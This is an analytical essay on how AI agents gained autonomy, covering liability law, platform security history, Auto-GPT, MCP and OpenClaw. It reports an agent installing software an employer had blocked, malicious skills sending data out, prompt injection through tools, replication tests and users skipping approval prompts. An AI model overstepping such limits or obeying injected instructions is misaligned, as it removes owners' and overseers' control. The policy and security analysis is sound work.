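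*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that doesn't know at first how harmful a new technology will be but learns over time. In the model, the best course is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster. Gans (2024), an economist who has also modelled the adoption of AI, describes this as a precautionary motive for delay. The model also implies that if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt more slowly. One reason is that a more powerful technology would do more damage if the fears proved right, so it's worth more to find out first.

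The theoretical model supports patience, which is nearly the reverse of the advice to build for the AI model six months away. It supports even more patience with agents that have broad access if the potential damage grows as fast as agents' time horizons (the length of tasks they can complete) have. It is unclear whether damage does grow that fast, because better AI models also make fewer mistakes.

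Companies won't adopt the technology at the best rate on their own if they don't bear all the damage it causes. According to Acemoglu and Lensman, a rule that treats all sectors alike helps but usually isn't enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* summarises their tentative policy advice as slower deployment, with a tax on machine learning and restrictions on its use in particular sectors. Gans recommends making AI adoption easier to reverse. For agents, this could mean keeping old versions of records or holding outgoing emails for an hour. These measures would make early release less dangerous, and developers could add them without waiting for a better model.

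### Who is liable when an agent does damage

An agent can't own property or pay compensation, so any liability must fall on a person or a company. Most countries have no special liability law for agents, so courts apply ordinary rules on contracts, negligence and defective products. The deployer is often the easiest party to sue because it dealt with the victim. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

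People who suffer harm may also have a claim against the software's maker. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024 for products sold from December 2026, treats software as a product. Victims must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but they don't have to prove negligence. The directive covers injury and damage to private property or data, but not a business's lost profits, which are a likely result of an agent's mistake at work.

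Contracts then move much of the loss between companies. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites OpenAI's business terms as an example of a provider disclaiming liability for what developers do to its models. Software suppliers also commonly cap what they owe a customer, often at about a year's fees. If a deployer pays $12,000 a year for an agent that does $100,000 of damage, such a cap limits the developer's share to 12%. By the arithmetic of the earlier example, the developer then has little reason to pay for review, while the deployer, which bears the rest of the loss, has a strong reason to insist on it.

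A contract between two companies doesn't stop an outsider from suing either of them. But a small developer may not have enough money to pay a large claim. A company with only $500,000 can lose no more than that, so the threat of a $5 million judgment deters it less than it would a company that could pay in full.

An outsider harmed by an agent must also work out whom to sue. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a user who lets an assistant improve a home internet connection. The assistant creates 17 copies of itself and brings in agents from other companies. Months later the FBI arrives, because one of the agents connected the house to a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and the rest say they followed the user's instructions. They argue that the law must be able to trace each action to a person before it can hold anyone responsible.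 They propose a new kind of company, run by AI systems but owned by identifiable people, with a digital certificate for every action it takes. The problem is much smaller today for an agent that works in one company's database, where the software that runs the agent can log every change.

Tsoy shows why making providers liable might do little to improve safety. If regulators move part of the existing liability from developers to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover it, and investment and profits stay the same. New liability does increase safety work, provided that most accident costs are avoidable. The first result assumes that victims are compensated either way. If the developer couldn't have paid, moving liability to a rich provider does make a difference, because a loss that used to fall on the victim now falls on a company that can prevent some of it.

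Liability can also discourage invention. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Some of the lost inventions might have been safer than the implants already in use. For ordinary software, *The Effect of Liability and Patch Release on Software Security* (2011) finds that how well liability works depends on how losses vary between customers. Patches can help however losses vary, as long as they are cheap to write or install. Patches help less when agents take irreversible actions, so liability matters more for those agents.

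### Proposals to regulate downstream developers

Williams and colleagues ask what regulators should do about companies that modify other companies' models. They count a company as a downstream developer if it trains a model further or builds software around the model, such as a harness, that gives it new abilities. They cite research in which most improvements of this kind raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and the training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original model's. A provider that tests its model before release may therefore be testing something much less capable than what its customers will build.

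One option is to regulate downstream developers directly, for example by making them register, test the modified model or report accidents. A regulator could then act against the company that created the risk. But there are very many of these companies. Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 customer organisations to 18,000 during 2023. Many downstream developers are small and would find compliance expensive, and they may know too little about the underlying model to test it properly.

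Regulators could instead require providers to check who their customers are, watch for dangerous modifications and cut off access when they find them. Providers might also have to leave a safety margin, so that a model stays within acceptable limits after customers improve it. This approach involves fewer companies, but no provider can foresee everything that thousands of developers will build, and one that tried to avoid all risk might forbid useful products. The lightest option is to pass no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and a clearer account of how existing liability law applies.

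Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance for both model providers and downstream developers, and ensuring that any regulation of providers covers risks from later modifications. They also recommend that regulators monitor downstream developers and be ready to impose narrow duties on those that can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. A developer could meet such a duty by showing that its product stays within the conditions under which the provider argued the model was safe.

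This order seems sensible given Laufer and colleagues' result, since a weak rule on developers alone can backfire. But the two proposals have different aims. Williams and colleagues focus mainly on severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. An agent that sends the wrong invoices would rarely pose a risk that severe, so disputes about it would still depend on contracts and ordinary liability law.

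Their definition also excludes companies that use a model without modifying it. An administrator who buys a finished agent and lets it write to a database without approval would probably face no new duties. Yet that setting may affect how much damage a mistake can cause more than anything the developer built.

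## What earlier software platforms did when developers asked for more access

Long before model providers did, owners of operating systems and social networks had to decide how much freedom to give outside developers. Their products were platforms, meaning that other companies built products on them, and the owners could limit what those companies' software could do. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that platform owners have a commercial reason to keep such limits loose while they compete for a market.

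Anderson starts from the fact that people choose a platform partly for its software. When developers came to believe that the PC would outsell Apple's Mac, they wrote for the PC first, which gave customers another reason to buy one. Once customers have paid for programs and learned to use them, switching is expensive. Anderson cites a result from economics that a company's customer base is worth about as much as it would cost all those customers to switch to a competitor. If a million customers would each have to spend $500 to switch, the base is worth about $500 million, which justifies large sacrifices to reach the market first.

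A company in this race has to win over developers even more than users, and security rules give developers extra work. Listing every file a program needs takes longer than letting it open anything, so developers may prefer a platform that doesn't require this. Anderson writes that "mandatory security would subtract value". He thought it perfectly rational in many such markets for a company to ship early and get the product right by version 3, leaving users to bear most of the consequences of its problems.

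This implies that platforms keep rules loose while they compete and can tighten them once developers have nowhere else to go. The tighter rules may not be meant to benefit users. Anderson notes that some printer makers had begun using cryptography so that their printers could detect competitors' toner cartridges and print at lower quality with them. Security is also hard to fix later. If a product has a million bugs and its defenders have found 100,000 of them, an attacker who finds just one has about a 90% chance of finding one the defenders missed.

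### Windows before and after 2002

Anderson's main example was Windows. Microsoft released Windows 95 and 98 with little or no security support. Windows NT had controls over what each program could reach, but most programs ran with administrator privilege and could change almost anything on the computer, so the controls often made no difference. Running programs this way spared developers the work of figuring out what access each one needed. A developer avoids the same work by giving an agent write access to a whole customer database when it only has to change renewal dates.

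Anderson inferred Microsoft's motive from its incentives and didn't quote any developer who had asked for weaker security. A simpler explanation for part of the weakness is that Windows 95 and 98 grew out of software for stand-alone computers, which were much less exposed to attack than computers on the internet.

Attacks including "I Love You", Code Red and Nimda led Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, to send all staff a memo on "trustworthy computing" in January 2002, according to Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012). In the memo, reproduced in The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002), Gates wrote that Microsoft had attracted users by adding features and making its platform "richly extensible". He told staff that they should now choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features. A USENIX conference slide, *Bill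 Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, cites a New York Times report that 7,000 Microsoft programmers would stop development that February for security training. Microsoft also created the Security Development Lifecycle, which its *Trustworthy Computing at 10* (2012) describes as a way to catch security problems early in development.

The timing fits Anderson's theory, since Windows had beaten the Mac years earlier. But Gates gave another reason. Microsoft was promoting .NET, a new system for building online services, and he wrote that some companies were slow to do business online because existing platforms weren't good enough. So Microsoft was trying to win a new market where poor security put customers off. Customer demand helped tighten security, which Microsoft had probably loosened earlier partly to please developers.

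Microsoft took years to limit the access it gave programs. Windows ran most programs with full administrator rights by default until Vista, which reached consumers in 2007. Many older programs then failed or set off permission prompts because their developers had assumed the programs would always have those rights.

### What developers and Facebook each wanted

Facebook's motives are better documented, because a lawsuit and several government investigations made its internal documents public. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) alleges that, from 2010, an app's developer could collect data about the friends of anyone who installed it, including their birthdays, photos, work histories and relationships. Facebook shared most of this by default. Friends who had never installed the app could stop it only by finding a separate settings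 page, and very few did. Developers ticked a box to accept Facebook's rules, and Facebook generally didn't vet them before granting access. Facebook later paid $5 billion to settle these allegations.

By August 2013, Facebook had decided to end apps' access to friends' data. The next month it audited a set of apps and found one that had made more than 450 million requests for data, about 33 for each of its monthly users. An employee commented that "we are giving out a lot here for no obvious reason". Facebook announced the restriction in April 2014 but let existing apps keep collecting friends' data for another year. Afterward, it privately let more than two dozen developers continue, some for months and others for years.

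Some developers pressed hard to keep their access. In December 2018 Damian Collins, then chair of a UK parliamentary committee, published internal emails in *Summary of key issues from the Six4Three files*. In one, from September 2014, the dating company Badoo warned Facebook of the "hugely detrimental effect" of losing friends' data, which it called integral to its product. By February 2015 Facebook had given Badoo access to a new interface that returned scrambled identifiers for friends who didn't use the app. This was less access than Badoo had before, but more than the new rules allowed ordinary developers.

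Facebook also had commercial plans for the data. In October 2012 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, considered charging developers about $0.10 per user per year to read data, with credit for anything they spent on Facebook advertising. A month later he favoured free access to data on friends who used the same app, if apps gave users a prominent way to share their content back to Facebook. When Twitter launched the video app Vine in January 2013, Facebook cut off Vine's access to friends' data the same day, with Zuckerberg's approval. In September 2013 an employee proposed that developers spend $250,000 a year on mobile advertising to keep access they would otherwise lose.

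Facebook had reason to open its platform to get apps that would keep people sharing, but it also had reason to close parts of it to earn revenue and protect itself from competitors. One employee wrote that removing access to friends' lists looked like an indirect way to sell more advertising. Privacy could still have been a motive. The Department of Justice also cites a 2013 survey in which users worried about sharing data with apps, and internal documents containing objections to people giving away their friends' information.

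Facebook's *Response to Six4Three Documents* (2018) objected that the emails came from an opponent in a lawsuit, who had picked them to tell one side of the story. It said the extensions were short-term and only kept apps from losing particular functions while developers updated their apps. That may be true of many extensions, but it is hard to reconcile with the allegation that some lasted until June 2018.

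The emails also contain little evidence about whether developer pressure led Facebook to grant access in the first place. They begin in 2012, when Facebook was already dominant, and show developers trying to keep the access they had. Ashkan Soltani, a former chief technologist at the US Federal Trade Commission, told the UK's DCMS Committee that Facebook was in effect inviting developers to spend their engineering time in exchange for user data. If he is right, Facebook offered access before developers had to ask, because it expected them to want it.

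The extra year for existing apps let one developer collect data on millions of people who had never installed his app. According to the *Complaint* (2019) by the SEC, the US securities regulator, an academic researcher created a Facebook app in November 2013 and agreed in June 2014 to supply data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. That summer and autumn, a survey firm paid about 270,000 people to install the app and take a personality test. Through them and their friends, the researcher obtained data on about 30 million Americans. If Facebook had applied its new restriction to every app at once, he could have collected data only on the people who installed the app.

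Companies often give notice before they withdraw an interface, because a sudden change would break their customers' products. Facebook's notice protected developers but left people who had never installed their apps exposed. Its rules forbade the researcher to sell the data, but its systems did not stop him. When a newspaper revealed the sale in December 2015, Facebook told him and Cambridge Analytica to delete the data. In 2016 it learned that he had handed over more than he and Cambridge Analytica had first admitted.

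Facebook became much stricter about new requests. Facebook (2018) told German parliamentary committees that it had rejected more than half of the apps submitted to its review process between April 2014 and April 2018. By then it could be this strict because developers who wanted to reach its users had no comparable alternative.

### Why Apple could review apps from the start

Anderson's theory fits Apple less well. When Apple entered the phone market in 2007, it faced established companies such as Nokia, Samsung and BlackBerry, so under the theory it should have courted developers with loose rules. Instead, it barred them from offering native apps, which run directly on the iPhone rather than in a web browser. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Rule 52 Order After Trial on the Merits* (2021), from an antitrust suit by the games company Epic, many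 developers then modified their iPhones to run unauthorised software, a practice known as jailbreaking. The security risks led Apple's executives to reconsider the ban, and in October 2007 the company announced that it would allow outside apps.

Apple seems to have made the decision quickly. *More Documents From Epic vs. Apple* (Tsai, 2021) quotes an account of an internal email that outlined nearly every core feature of the App Store. Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, agreed to it 45 minutes later.

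Pressure from developers therefore helped to open the iPhone, but Apple still had to approve every app, according to Cult of Mac's account of the company's 2008 call for submissions. Even so, the American store opened with 452 outside apps from 312 developers, and by 2019 it held more than 300,000 games alone.

Apple could insist on reviewing apps partly because developers already wanted access to the iPhone. They were writing apps for it although Apple forbade this, so a legal route was an improvement even with an approval process. The terms were also good, since Apple gave away its basic programming tools and took a 30% commission when distributing boxed software cost 40% to 50%.

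Apple also had more to lose from a bad app than Facebook did. It made its money from phones, and Jobs said the store was meant to add value to the iPhone and so sell more of them. An app that crashed the phone would have damaged the product Apple was trying to establish. Misuse of friends' data did Facebook little harm until the public heard about it. This difference between the two companies is probably the most important one for agents, because it concerns who is harmed by failures and doesn't depend on who is ahead in the market.

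The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found that app review could help developers. Users who trusted the store downloaded apps freely, which was especially valuable to small, little-known developers. Mandatory security adds value to a platform when fear keeps users away. Review also had drawbacks, including delays and mistaken rejections.

It is less clear how much safety came from Apple's control of distribution. The judge found that most of the security benefits came from reviewing apps, and that Apple could review them without forcing developers to sell through its store. Apple had considered doing this while developing the iPhone's software. An Apple executive testified that Macs, which allow apps from outside Apple's store, had a malware problem compared with iPhones, but the judge gave this little weight because Apple collected malware data only for Macs.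 The exclusive store also protected Apple's commission, so Apple, like Facebook, had more than one reason for its restrictions.

### How far the comparison applies to agents

A model is a weaker platform than Windows was. People bought PCs for the programs they could run, but a passenger who asks an airline's agent to change a flight rarely knows or cares which model it uses. Other developers' products therefore do little to attract the public to a model, and its provider has less reason than Microsoft had to win developers' loyalty with loose rules. That incentive is stronger where a provider runs its own assistant and invites others to build connectors and add-ons for it, since people may choose an assistant partly for what it connects to.

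Developers can also replace a model far more easily than they could rewrite a Windows program for the Mac. The Salesforce agent described earlier uses models from two providers. By Anderson's reckoning, if switching costs a developer $500 instead of $50,000, a provider's customer base is worth a hundredth as much. Providers then have less reason to release early, because they gain less from attracting customers first.

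But easy switching also makes it harder to tighten the rules later. Facebook could reject half of the apps it reviewed because developers had nowhere comparable to go. A model provider that imposes an unpopular approval requirement may lose customers to a competitor within days. Providers probably have less reason than Microsoft had to gamble on lasting dominance, but more reason to worry about losing each customer who objects to a safeguard. This holds only while competing models are about equally good at the task. A provider with a clear lead could behave more like Apple, and one whose customers had built everything around its harness could have some of the lock-in that Microsoft had.

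The apps in the Facebook case mostly read data, while agents also act on it, so developers have more reason to ask for write access. An agent that can only look up renewal dates saves a salesperson much less work than one that can change them. Providers that charge by the token also earn more when an agent keeps working without waiting for anyone, which gives them a reason to allow it.

However, a customer is more likely to notice an agent's mistakes. Most of the 30 million people whose data went to Cambridge Analytica had no way of knowing, and Facebook didn't publicly acknowledge this until March 2018. A company whose agent deletes its customer records will usually find out quickly, which gives vendors a reason for caution that Facebook lacked. But outsiders whose information an agent leaks would mostly have no way of knowing, like the friends on Facebook.

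A model provider would also find it difficult to copy Apple. Apple could examine a finished app before anyone installed it from the store. A model provider sees the requests that reach its model, but the harness and the permissions are usually on someone else's computers. OpenAI reviewed applications in the early days of its API, but an agent's behaviour depends heavily on instructions and data that it receives after any such review. Even Apple had trouble with behaviour that began after approval. In August 2020 Epic hid a payment option in an update to its game Fortnite, and Apple approved the update. Epic switched the option on from its own servers ten days later.

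Finally, model providers sell agents that compete with their customers' products. A provider that lets its own coding agent run without approval prompts will find it awkward to deny developers the same freedom, which adds to the pressure to grant more access. But competition also gives the provider a reason unrelated to safety to restrict outside agents, much as Facebook cut off Vine. A limit on outside agents is therefore better evidence of caution if the provider also applies it to its own agents.

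## How outside developers gave language models autonomy, from Auto-GPT to OpenClaw

Model providers never had as much control over agents as Apple had over the iPhone, where it could keep outside apps off until it was ready for them. Anyone with API access to a model could write a program that kept the model working by itself. The founder of a video game company wrote one in March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4.

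### How a harness makes a model act

On its own, a model can write an email but can't send one. It outputs a request to use a tool, and the harness carries out the request. The harness then adds the result to the text so far and sends all of it back to the model, repeating this until the model gives a final answer or the run reaches a limit. If the harness has an approval prompt, it appears just before a tool runs. A developer can remove the prompt by changing a few lines of the harness, without changing the model.

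The model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness resends the whole history each time. But a model can take in only so much text at once. GPT-4's standard version at first accepted about 8,000 tokens, so if each step added 500 tokens, the history would reach the limit after 16 steps. The harness then has to shorten the history or save notes in files that the agent can search later. These notes are the agent's memory, and gaps in them cause failures. For example, an agent that has lost the record of a failed attempt may repeat it over and over.

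A run usually begins when a user sends a message, but a harness can also start one on a timer. For example, it might run the agent every half hour with a standing instruction to read new emails and deal with anything urgent. The timer doesn't make the model more capable, but it lets the agent act without a new request, perhaps when nobody is watching.

### Tools and loops in 2023

Before releasing GPT-4 to the public, OpenAI gave several early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, to test as agents. ARC ran the model in a simple loop that let it execute code and delegate work to copies of itself, then checked whether it could acquire resources and replicate without human help. According to OpenAI, these versions were ineffective at replicating. The result was preliminary, because ARC could not train the model further for the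 task and had not tested the version that OpenAI released.

ARC tested for a severe and fairly exotic danger. Its result gave some reassurance that running GPT-4 in a loop wouldn't cause a catastrophe, but it couldn't show how often an agent with access to someone's email and files would make a damaging mistake.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. On March 23 it announced ChatGPT plugins, which let the chatbot use other companies' services. It gave them to a small group first, and said its testers had found that, without further safeguards, plugins could allow prompt injection and fraudulent emails. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) notes that plugins often couldn't coordinate several steps of a task.

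Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a game company, released Auto-GPT as free software on March 30. A user gave the agent a name, a role, an objective and up to five goals. The program split the objective into smaller tasks and worked through them, browsing the web and managing files. By default, it asked the user to approve each action. The instructions included a warning against using its "continuous mode", which skipped this step. Auto-GPT quickly became the top trending project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

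Researchers at Princeton and Google had already published this loop in October 2022 as a method called ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. Richards put the idea into a program that anyone with some technical skill and a paid OpenAI account could run, and he didn't need OpenAI's approval.

Auto-GPT invented facts, got stuck repeating tasks and ran up large bills. GPT-4 cost $0.03 per thousand input tokens and $0.06 per thousand output tokens, so a step that sent 7,000 tokens and got 1,000 back cost 27 cents. Fifty such steps cost $13.50, whether or not they achieved anything. Avram Piltch wrote in Tom's Hardware that April that Auto-GPT "might be too autonomous to be useful", because it neither asked clarifying questions nor let users correct it. METR later put GPT-4's time horizon at roughly five minutes. Many people evidently wanted an agent in 2023, but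 no model could yet do much when used as one.

OpenAI made such agents easier to build on June 13, when it introduced function calling. Until then, a harness often had to parse ordinary prose to identify which tool the model was calling. OpenAI trained its models to produce a structured request instead, which made the loop much more reliable. In the announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that untrusted text from a tool could steer a model into unintended actions, and advised developers to get users' confirmation before the agent took any action with real-world effects, such as sending an email, posting online or making a purchase.

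Developers could ignore this, since their own software ran the tools. It is unclear how much Auto-GPT's popularity influenced OpenAI. The announcement referred to lessons from plugins, which OpenAI had planned before Auto-GPT existed.

Later in the year, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) tested agents in more detail. They built four simple agents and gave them 12 tasks related to acquiring resources, copying themselves and adapting to new challenges. The agents could complete only the easiest tasks. These results were again evidence about extreme risks, and they came months after Auto-GPT had made the loop public.

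### Did the rules for connecting agents come too late?

Even with function calling, developers still had to connect each service by hand. Connecting 10 agent products to 20 services could take 200 connectors, but with a common standard it would take only 30 pieces of software, one for each product and each service. Anthropic released such a standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. A company that wants agents to use its service sets up an MCP server. An agent's harness gets a list of tools from the server, passes their descriptions to the model, and sends the model's requests to the server.

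Many early servers ran on the user's own computer, where they needed little protection from strangers. A server on the internet has to check who is connecting (authentication) and what they may do (authorization). The first specification left both out of the core standard, though its developers wrote that they were considering ways to add them (Model Context Protocol, *Overview*, 2024). Its rules for tools recommended, but didn't require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool request (Model Context Protocol, 2024).

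The Model Context Protocol (MCP) added an authorization framework on March 26, 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The framework uses OAuth, a common system that lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password. Many developers had already adopted MCP. That same month, Hou and colleagues described thousands of community-built servers, most of which were probably older than the framework.

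OpenAI adopted MCP on the day of the update. Its announcement came after the new specification, according to VentureBeat's *The open source Model Context Protocol was just updated*. Willison (2025), in *MCP 🤝 OpenAI Agents SDK*, quotes OpenAI as saying it was also working on support in its API and ChatGPT's desktop app. By July 2026, MCP's main software kits were being downloaded nearly half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). So the authorization rules came after the first few thousand servers but before most of the growth.

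However, Model Context Protocol (2025) made authorization optional, so its requirements for authorization applied only to developers who chose to support it. Later versions tightened these requirements. In May 2026, guidance from the US National Security Agency, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), noted that authorization was still optional and concluded that MCP's "rapid proliferation has outpaced the development of its security model". It also warned that a server could often change what it did after a user had approved it, without asking again.

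In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 live servers on the internet. About 41% let anyone use their tools without authentication. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one, which a company had meant to keep internal, exposed more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and addresses.

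*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 92% of 414 servers lacked OAuth. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 70%, which includes the 29% of their servers that used a fixed password-like key instead. *Exposed by Design* also lists 687 tools that run operating-system commands without authentication. These are more worrying because anyone who could reach one could run any command on the machine behind it.

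One weakness stems fairly directly from a wish for convenience. With OAuth, someone normally registers an app with a service before the app can connect. The March 2025 specification recommended letting agents register themselves automatically, partly because manual registration "would create friction for users". Zhou and colleagues later tested 119 servers that allowed automatic registration and found flaws in how 115 of them handled it. In July 2026 the protocol's maintainers marked the feature for eventual removal.

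Developers' requests could also improve safety. The protocol's main change in July 2026 was a redesign that makes servers easier to run at large scale, which developers had wanted badly. It also lets a server pause to ask the user a question without holding a connection open. The database company Supabase said this would let its tools check with the user before running a query that would delete data. But Model Context Protocol (2026) still only recommends that a person be able to refuse a tool request.

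MCP began with a model provider, Anthropic, which published the standard before outside developers built the servers. Anthropic was probably anticipating demand, since a standard is useless unless others adopt it, but developers didn't have to pressure it to act. In December 2025 it gave up sole control of MCP by handing it to a fund that it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block, as described in Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing of the Agentic AI Foundation*.

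### How OpenClaw spread

In November 2025 Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released a free AI agent called Warelay. He renamed it several times, once after Anthropic complained that "Clawdbot" was too close to "Claude", and settled on OpenClaw in January 2026. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and works with a model the user chooses, such as Claude, DeepSeek or GPT. Users give it instructions through messaging apps, and it can read email, manage a calendar, handle files and run commands. It is designed to act proactively, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

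Few people noticed the project at first. *Agents Unleashed* dates the surge of interest to late January, when a post on the technology forum Hacker News mentioned it. *Open season* (Buntz, 2026) reports that by mid-February OpenClaw had 196,000 stars on GitHub and two million weekly users. On March 2 it had 247,000 stars, a gain of nearly 4,000 a day. A star is only a bookmark, so the count measures curiosity better than use.

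Security experts thought the danger was part of the attraction. In *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026), Ben Seri of the security company Zafran said of OpenClaw that "the only rule is that it has no rules". Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that giving such an agent more access makes it both more fun and more dangerous. A great many people went out of their way to install OpenClaw even though cautious products were available, which is very direct evidence of demand for autonomy.

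One of the project's own maintainers, known as Shadow, warned people who couldn't use a command line that OpenClaw was "far too dangerous of a project for you to use safely". The research company Gartner called it an unacceptable cybersecurity risk. Internet scans found hundreds of copies that strangers could reach without authentication. An update in February fixed more than 40 security flaws.

Add-ons were a particular problem because nobody was vetting them properly before people installed them. OpenClaw users can install "skills", which are folders of instructions for doing a task. The agent follows these instructions with whatever access the user has given it, so a skill for summarising invoices could also include an instruction to send copies of them to a stranger. Researchers at the networking company Cisco found an outside developer's skill that sent data out without the user's knowledge.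 Buntz reports that Cisco also examined 31,000 skills for agents and found at least one vulnerability in 26% of them. A vulnerability is usually a mistake that an attacker could exploit, so this doesn't mean that a quarter of the skills were malicious.

OpenClaw also weakened employers' control. An administrator can stop Salesforce's own agent from changing records, but that setting may not restrict OpenClaw when a salesperson runs it on a laptop and lets it use the customer database through a web browser. Cobus Greyling of the AI company Kore.ai told Buntz about a similar case, in which an employee whose company had blocked the installation of an application asked Claude Code to install it, and it did. In such cases the user effectively becomes the deployer, and the organisation that would suffer from a mistake may not know an agent is in use.

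On February 14, 2026, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a foundation would take over the project. Altman said Steinberger would work on the next generation of personal agents. According to Tech Brew's *The race to create the new, safer OpenClaw*, the goal was an agent simple enough for Steinberger's mother to use. This goal was very different from Shadow's advice. Olson (2026), in *OpenClaw Might Be a Security Nightmare for OpenAI*, thought making such an agent secure enough for businesses could take longer than the market realised.

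### Which products were a response

Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* reports that OpenClaw's popularity led Anthropic, Nvidia, Perplexity and others to speed up work on autonomous agents. "Every single company" needed an OpenClaw strategy, said Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, at its conference in the week of March 16. But the launches that followed owed quite different amounts to OpenClaw:

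| Product | Date | Was it a response to OpenClaw? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work | January 2026 | Probably not; it came out before OpenClaw's surge |
| Nvidia's NemoClaw, services that add security and reliability to OpenClaw | March 2026 | Yes; it could not exist without OpenClaw |
| Anthropic's Dispatch, which starts Cowork tasks from a phone | March 2026 | Partly, perhaps; it extends an earlier product |
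| Perplexity's business version of Computer, and a preview of Personal Computer | March 2026 | Partly; the company already sold agents but promoted these as safer than OpenClaw |
| Microsoft's ClawPilot, a desktop based on OpenClaw | In internal testing by May 2026 | Yes |

Anthropic also influenced OpenClaw. Axios reports that Cowork attracted a lot of attention, especially within the industry, and that this drew more users to OpenClaw. Anthropic said it built Cowork after seeing people use Claude Code for many kinds of work besides programming, so the demand it was responding to came from users of its own product.

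A week after Dispatch, Anthropic let Claude control a Mac's mouse, keyboard and screen. Anthropic had offered developers an experimental version of computer control in October 2024, more than a year before Steinberger released OpenClaw, so the feature did not begin as a response to OpenClaw. OpenClaw may have sped up the Mac release, but only internal plans could show by how much, and Axios doesn't cite any.

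Microsoft changed its position most visibly. In February its chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus, but by May the company was testing its own product based on it. The two positions can be consistent, since a company may think a program too dangerous to run as it is and still want a safer version. But a serious security objection didn't keep Microsoft out of the market for long.

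In March, China's central government moved to restrict OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing leaks and unauthorised deletion of data. Meanwhile, Tencent and Z.ai announced services based on it, and local governments in several technology hubs offered support to businesses that built on it.

### Who moved first

Outside developers moved first in some respects. Auto-GPT let agents run in a loop without supervision before OpenAI offered anything similar to the public. OpenClaw combined standing access to someone's whole digital life with a harness that works without being prompted, and large companies followed within months. But OpenAI had announced tools for ChatGPT before Auto-GPT appeared, and Anthropic had released the standard connections, a coding agent and computer control before OpenClaw.

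Neither Richards nor Steinberger faced the usual commercial pressure. Their software was free, and customers weren't threatening to leave for a competitor. They could release it early because they had no safety team to satisfy and little to lose if it went wrong. Demand played its part after release, when huge numbers of people adopted the software and companies saw a market for it. When an API is open, even the least cautious capable programmer can release an agent and show every company whether people want it.

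More capable models explain much of the difference between the two projects. Auto-GPT and OpenClaw share a basic design, and both attracted enormous attention within weeks of being noticed. The models available in 2023 couldn't sustain the work, but by early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was well over a hundred times GPT-4's. Demand alone was therefore not enough to make agents common in 2023.

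Public demand also seems to have been weaker than companies' race to build agents suggests. Tech Brew reports that Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, peaked at 2.8 million weekly users, compared with 900 million for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's browser agent reportedly fell below one million. Companies were building agents because they expected businesses to want them and because competitors were building them, not because most users were asking for them.

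### Safer than OpenClaw, riskier than a chatbot

Most of the new products offered more protection than OpenClaw. One technology founder quoted by Axios called Dispatch "OpenClaw for grown-ups" and guessed that it did 90% of the same things 90% more securely. Those percentages are only an impression, and Perplexity's claim to be more secure was part of a sales pitch. Still, companies evidently believed that safety would win customers. Demand for OpenClaw had led to demand for less risky products with the same abilities.

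Whether people ended up safer depends on what they would have used otherwise. Suppose an OpenClaw user has a 1% chance of a serious loss each year, and a better-protected agent cuts this to 0.1%. If a million people switch, there will be 9,000 fewer losses a year. But if the safer product also attracts ten million people who would have stayed with a chatbot that can't act, they will suffer 10,000 losses a year, and the total will rise. Several of the launches came while Meta and Amazon were dealing with accidents involving their own agents, so the companies had reason to know that better-protected agents could still be unsafe.

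OpenClaw added safeguards as it grew, but not all of its safeguards were on by default. The foundation released version 2.0 on August 30, 2026. TechSpot lists several improvements, including a way to keep passwords out of the model's view and approvals that expire if an automated task changes its behaviour. The expiring approvals address much the same problem that the NSA had found in MCP. But the sandbox, which confines an agent's code to a sealed-off part of the computer, was still off unless the user turned it on. A review in The Register also criticised the program for storing passwords and keys without encryption, and noted that the release made OpenClaw easier to install without making it secure by default.

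The default sandbox setting matters more with each new group of users. The hobbyists who installed OpenClaw in January could mostly be expected to find the setting and understand it. An easier installer brings in people who can't be expected to, and they will probably never change the default.

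## How users' approval habits led to agents that run without asking

Claude Code was cautious by default, unlike OpenClaw, whose sandbox stayed off until a user turned it on. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes the original permissions as "purposefully conservative", because the agent asked for approval before every command and every change to a file. Users who disliked this could set up a sandbox, but it took much less effort to start the agent with an option called "dangerously-skip-permissions". In August 2026, Anthropic stopped showing most of the prompts by default because so many users were finding ways to avoid them.

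### What people do with approval prompts

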